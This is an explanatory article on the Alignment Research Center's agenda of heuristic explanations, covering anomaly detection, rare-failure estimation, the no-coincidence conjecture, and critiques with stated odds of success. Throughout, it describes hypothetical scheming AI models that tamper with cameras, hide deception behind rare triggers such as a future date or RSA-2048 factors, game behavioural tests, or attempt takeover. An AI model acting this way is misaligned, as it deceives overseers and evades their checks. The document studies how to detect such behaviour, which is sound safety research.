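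Matolcsi called the idea clever but saw gaps. If an AI hired people to do the tampering, deleting some of the actions that led to the hiring would probably produce either a full cover-up or none. If a thief did the tampering, deleting half of an honest AI's actions would leave half the cameras undefended and make the AI look guilty. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Checking every selection of actions would also take far too long (a plan of 100 actions has about 10³⁰ selections), although Matolcsi expected that a cleverer search could avoid this.

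Matolcsi's most basic complaint was that the repair had little to do with heuristic explanations. A researcher could delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, without any explanation of the model, and he supported such experiments. As he understood it, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with one camera". But an honest plan also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted pictures contradict each other.

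The method was no more definite by 2026. Winer wrote in his post for ARC that nobody had yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture and that there was no serious evidence for it. He could not explain in detail how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the work aside for the time being. He listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main part was to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

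### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2023 advertisement, a reader asked what a heuristic estimator would be good for. Christiano replied that using one for adversarial training was "significantly more straightforward" than using it for ELK, though he had considered the adversarial training use in less detail.

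In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. This fails if nobody can find such an input. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice a detail that doesn't fit, such as an implausible president.

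Christiano's version replaces the single input with a distribution of inputs. It starts with a trusted test that decides whether an action is catastrophic. A second network, perhaps a language model prompted to suggest situations where the original model would behave badly, searches for a distribution on which catastrophe is relatively likely. The estimator calculates the probability of catastrophe on that distribution, and a step of gradient descent adjusts the original model to lower it. In Hilton's example, the testers could randomize the president's name and the other details they are unsure of, hoping that some combination would convince the model, without needing to know which one.

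Suppose the model misbehaves only when three internal neurons fire together, and each fires on one input in a million. If they fire independently, all three fire together with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the failure once. But in 3 million inputs each neuron should fire about three times, which is enough to roughly estimate its frequency. If the tester can see from the weights that the three firing together would cause the failure, multiplying their frequencies gives an estimate of the failure probability.

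Multiplying the probabilities is accurate only to the extent that the presumption of independence holds. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a companion post, Matolcsi imagined a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, independence gives a probability of 8 in a trillion that a prompt has all three. But if the same two prompts had all three properties, the observed rate would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. This correlation comes from the prompts people write and may not be represented in the model. ARC's position was that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi thought this was reasonable for catching a scheming model, but not for predicting how often an ordinary model would misbehave by accident.

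Even a perfect estimator would depend on the test for catastrophe. If tampered cameras can fool the test, training a model to pass it won't prevent the tampering. Christiano suggested that the test might come from a slower trusted model or from a solution to ELK, and he described ELK and adversarial training as, in some sense, the two halves of the alignment problem.

### Experiments on rare outputs

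Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformers had one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranked a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They tested eight kinds of random input, including Python code, Spanish text and strings of hexadecimal characters. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

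Two of the methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a distribution skewed towards those likely to make the model output the target token, then weighted each result to correct for the skew. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other explored combinations of tokens.

Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to ARC's own style, split the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing the first part from any run with the second part from any other turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method used sorting to count the successful pairs without checking each one.

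Both importance sampling methods did better than ARC's method, and all three beat naive sampling. A simpler method that fitted a Gaussian barely improved on guessing a constant. These results are only limited evidence against ARC's approach, because ARC's method used only the last layer's activations and ignored the structure of the earlier layers.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like theirs because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

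In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the benchmark and found that the methods' ranking depended on how they scored errors. Wu and Hilton's main score penalized an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. It was also undefined for estimates of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had therefore fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

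Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that could handle zeros, along with a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and samples internal activations at each step. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with ARC's method on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method did better than the new one because it tends to overestimate. That bias might be acceptable in a safety audit, but it makes the estimates less accurate overall.

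Others have worked on rare failures without ARC's kind of explanation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model that samples its words at random would give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They steered copies of the model towards unsafe answers and reweighted the results, which took far fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

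ARC's best result so far on rare events comes from the wide random networks described earlier. ARC reported in 2026 that cumulant propagation, using about as much computation as N samples, sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. If N is a million, that would mean estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million inputs, which sampling would almost certainly miss. But random networks have no learned trigger, and detecting deception depends on finding one in a trained network.

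### Triggers too rare to train on

Some triggers might defeat even a good estimator. Matolcsi cited an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Once computers are powerful enough, someone will factor it, and the model can easily check the factors by multiplying them. But an input drawn from any distribution that testers write beforehand would have only an astronomically small chance of containing the right factors. Even if the estimator were exactly right, the probability it gave for bad behavior would be too small to change the model in training.

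ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. In his talk, Hilton suggested a possible way around a similar difficulty. Testers might define a distribution by a property, such as all inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros, even if they can't produce an example. An estimator that reasons about structure might be able to use that description. The same approach might work for "inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048", but only if the testers already suspected that trigger.

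Matolcsi worried more that good estimates might be impossible for real models. He asked how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. Too many unlikely routes lead to that ending, and if the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there. ARC again usually replied that it only needed to match what the model knows. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that standard meant. In the clearest reading he could find, a schemer has its own estimate of how likely its trigger is to appear, and ARC would need to extract that estimate. He pointed out that getting a model to reveal a belief it wants to hide is more or less the original ELK problem.

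## How others judged the plan's chances

In a long comment under the 2023 advertisement, Spencer Becker-Kahn, an outsider who posted as carboniferous_umbraculum, questioned whether ARC's open problems were worth anyone's time. Becker-Kahn had not studied the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence closely, but took it to be ARC's main advertisement for this kind of research and found it unconvincing. In Becker-Kahn's view, the paper mostly offered open problems, and many open problems in mathematics are not interesting. Becker-Kahn argued that a problem deserves attention if solving it would take new ideas, if other results depend on the answer, or if stating it clears up a confusion. The paper discussed its uses in machine learning only in the last appendix, so Becker-Kahn thought anyone who dropped other work to join ARC would be trusting a vision that ARC had not yet explained.

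Jenner (2022), an earlier outside reader, made a milder version of the same complaint. In *ARC paper*, a summary for an alignment forum, he observed that ARC's 60-page paper contained almost no explicit discussion of alignment. He didn't consider the paper a must-read for everyone and recommended reading the ELK report first, though he found the mathematics interesting in its own right.

Christiano replied to Becker-Kahn that this was "a reasonable perception and opinion". He wrote that ARC's posts on gliders and anomaly detection were not particularly clear and didn't give a complete picture. He was fairly convinced that heuristic estimators would be useful, so the team had concentrated on designing them. He hoped to write a proper case within a few weeks.

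In 2024 ARC published an overview, written by Hilton, with a diagram that put heuristic explanations at the base. These supported anomaly detection and the estimation of rare failures, which in turn supported ELK and alignment. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial that spring, thought the plan relied too heavily on heuristic explanations. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's programme for deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid systems like the Game of Life. Automata may well be interesting, but he saw no reason to expect the rest of physics to follow from them, and just as little evidence that independence assumptions were the natural language for describing neural networks. He asked, for example, which assumptions would account for the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that generates images, and ARC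 had no guess.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He was comfortable defending the search for some mathematical notion of explanation, and he thought independence assumptions were a reasonable best guess. He conceded that ARC had focused too much on the detailed properties an estimator should have. But he saw little promise in relying on explanations that people can follow, because a capable AI would have concepts that people have no words for, and because interpretability had so far rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks.

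Vaintrob thought practical tasks were the wrong test for a young science, and pointed to strong evidence that interpretability researchers had found meaningful features inside networks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also outside ARC, doubted that this was much progress. He argued that each feature covers only a tiny fraction of what a model does, and estimated that human-written explanations recover approximately none of the training compute. This is more a criticism of the rival approach than support for ARC's.

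### Whether explanations exist

Vaintrob partly changed his mind in 2025. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* he wrote that he had left ARC believing that logic and statistics were separate subjects, and that arguments like the one about twin primes happened to involve both. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that ARC had identified an interesting class of questions combining the two. He had missed the importance of the no-coincidence principle.

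The principle comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Suppose that 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%. Mathematicians would expect somebody to find an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof. The principle doesn't cover small coincidences. Hilton explained that 10 bits can pick out one possibility from about 1,000, so if each possibility has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. ARC expects a reason only when coincidences are much more common than that.

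The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a version of the no-coincidence principle precise enough that it could be proved false. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman wrote for ARC in 2025, states one for reversible circuits. These are networks of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. The circuit's input and output are each 3n bits long, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

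If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A circuit that behaved randomly would send each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as the one that flips every bit, but they have it because of their structure. ARC conjectures that a fast checking program exists which reads a circuit together with a reasonably short hint, and which meets two conditions:

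- For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, which a proof checker could never do. Replacing 99% with 100% would turn the conjecture into NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. An earlier draft of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could have passed that test without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

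Aaronson and a colleague at the University of Texas at Austin looked for a version of the no-coincidence conjecture about neural networks. A random network is a suitable test case only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a strange pattern might not be a coincidence. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) used an approximation from physics to show when this holds for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights. The activation function must be nonlinear and average zero over Gaussian inputs. The S-shaped function tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not. With ReLU, two initially uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of neurons, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output fixes this by making its average zero.

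In Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture, the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, this doesn't look rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so one such output is expected on average, and if the outputs are close to independent, there will be none about 37% of the time. Requiring only half of the n numbers to be negative would make the coincidence rare. Dunbar and Aaronson were agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. Their result provides a setting for testing it but isn't evidence either way.

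Vaintrob still had doubts because some true statements have no proof, and a program can have a property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. Winer's 2026 post for ARC took up the cryptographic problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does on each input. If a finished network were scrambled this way, ARC's analysis would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this by building the explanation during training, but Matolcsi pointed out that a company that had already trained its base model would have to train a new one from scratch.

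Matolcsi, who was at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, found the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues had checked many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple heuristic reason for them. The worst exception was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture says that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it. But treating the pairs of rows as independent suggests that large Hadamard matrices should not exist, and nobody at ARC could find a simple argument that corrected this estimate. Matolcsi thought it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on the conjecture either being false or having a simple explanation.

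The example has since become slightly more awkward. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reported that Levent Alpöge and others, with help from the AI model Claude, had found tables of size 668 and every other missing size up to 2,000. These examples make the conjecture look a little more likely to be true, but they don't provide the general reason that ARC's principle requires.

### Whether anyone can find them

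ARC itself expected finding explanations to be the harder problem. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which Christiano wrote for ARC in 2022, divided the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they apply to a new case. He expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. He had no simple story about why finding explanations should be feasible, and called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

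Christiano hoped that an explanation need be no larger than the network it explains, so that a search could find both in parallel with a similar amount of computation. The Game of Life shows that this can't be quite right. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a pattern in its behaviour might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. In the glider example, however, gliders matter only because they often appear by chance in the simulation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them too. Christiano had no proof that this works in general, and no clear counterexample.

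He also considered whether ARC was playing a "shell game", moving the whole difficulty of alignment into the words "finding explanations". He answered that a formal definition would at least turn a philosophical problem into a search with a checkable answer. If the search proved infeasible, interpretability researchers would still have a precise goal and some concrete examples of where it fails.

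Matolcsi worried most about what ARC called empirical regularities, facts that a model learned from its data and that have no explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because Barack Obama became president. No analysis of the weights will recover that history, so an explanation has to accept the fact as given. But if ARC could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a fact learned from data, the explanation would be useless for alignment, and Matolcsi did not know how to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to accept.

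ARC planned at the time to avoid drawing one. An automatic search would build the explanation piece by piece within a limited computing budget, and a scoring rule would reward it for explaining what mattered. ARC called the problem of designing this rule "capacity allocation". A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without ever having connected the two. A rule that rewards deeper explanations could then lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and the budget might run out before the search reached anything to do with deception. Restricting the search to what the model understands would solve this, but Matolcsi wasn't sure the restriction even made sense.

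Explanations also have to account for agents and tools outside the model. People expect to find food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even without knowing how the food got there. An explanation of an AI's behaviour would probably need similar steps. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" is equally true of an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

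One reader thought Matolcsi was asking for too much. The reader argued that gradient descent already determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives, without anyone specifying the split, and that a search for explanations might copy that split. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, but the search would have to uncover scheming reliably, even when doing so made no difference to performance, while ignoring countless other facts that made no difference either.

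Hilton agreed with part of the criticism. He thought the best case for the agenda rested on a more limited goal, developing a formal framework that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks and that would probably be useful for something. At first he thought ARC might be able to do this without an answer on empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, he decided that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic alignment application, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. ARC could formally define the inputs by generating them with another network, but it would then have to explain that network too. Hilton still thought the problem would be easier to work on once ARC had a notion of explanation to start from.

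### Christiano's answer in 2026

Christiano answered the objection after his return by dropping part of the old plan. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this had been dangerous, since "the model tells the truth" might be accepted in the same way. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a certain opponent, ARC should be able to calculate this from the two programs more accurately than it could by spending the same effort on playing the games. Only facts about data from the outside world may be taken as given, and simpler facts are preferred. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this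 model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself and so would be a poor assumption about the data.

He also thought ARC no longer needed capacity allocation for the computational part. ARC used to look for an explanation of one chosen behaviour, but it now wants a single explanation that captures all the structure a model has learned and helps with any typical question about the model. The estimator would handle unstructured detail by using more computing time.

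This explains much better where the line falls. ARC can't accept a model's good behaviour as a brute fact because the model's weights compute it, whereas nobody has to derive gravity from falling apples and the orbiting Moon, which are facts about the world. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, so most of the objection about difficulty remains. ARC must now explain all of a network's learned structure, which it hasn't yet managed for the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. A smaller version of the capacity allocation problem also remains, because ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, which should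 include everything the model could have learned about its environment. This assumes that ARC can separate what a network has learned about the world from the mechanisms that use that knowledge. Matolcsi had doubted that this would be easy, and Christiano agreed that there was "still real work" in telling the two apart.

Winer gave a simple case in which the separation works. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre. ARC can estimate the centre from samples, then calculate the model's average output from the model's structure. This is somewhat more accurate than running the model on the same samples. He argued that learning about the world from samples is safe because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good to people. But he wrote that ARC had spent very little time on real data. In reply to Christiano's update, Matolcsi said he was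 no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

### Whether alignment is in the computation

Some readers of *Returning to ARC* had objections that would apply even if ARC could explain every network. One argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens afterwards, not a property of the model. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. So a complete account of the computation wouldn't show which differences matter, just as a full record of an employee's actions doesn't show whether they did what the manager really wanted.

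ARC's method needs someone to choose the question it is used to answer. Christiano told another reader that the word "trying" would never appear in the output of ARC's system. Developers would instead ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, so they would not have to define good intentions. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. Christiano accepted that detecting a takeover hidden well enough to survive an investigation would require further philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe. Winer thought the most neglected part of ARC's agenda was choosing what to align a model to.

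Another reader asked why a model that had learned to game behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a test based on mechanisms, unlike a behavioural one, could penalize the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour outside training. ARC would still have to check that any such test works against a scheming model.

A commenter also warned that compact explanations of how AI systems do things might help people build more capable ones. Someone else called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check, and was pretty confident the plan would fail. Christiano agreed that it might fail but said it had nothing to do with P = NP. ARC needs only the narrower claim that explaining a trained network is not much harder than training it.

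### The stated odds

| Whose estimate | Year | Claim | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | 2025 | The ambitious plan works | Usually 10–20% |
| Matolcsi | 2025 | The ambitious plan works | About 0% |
| Christiano | 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |
| Christiano | 2026 | All computational phenomena have good explanations | "Very likely" |
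| Christiano | 2026 | Explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it | Less than 50% |

Christiano's 10% estimate has a deadline, and the staff estimates may not have had one, so the figures don't show that ARC became less confident. His most ambitious goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, making the methods work on real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He also estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the overall risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

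Matolcsi knew that his figure might sound overconfident. He wrote that, given the stakes, he would have stayed at ARC if he had put the chances any higher. He also admitted that he had never managed to describe the plan in a way Christiano and Xu thought was right, so he may have been rejecting something he only partly understood. ARC supported him in writing the criticism and directed readers to it on its blog. He still thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful technique along the way. A single method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks would leave him "extremely impressed and surprised" and give him hope for more realistic models.

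Christiano thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months, or some time in 2027.
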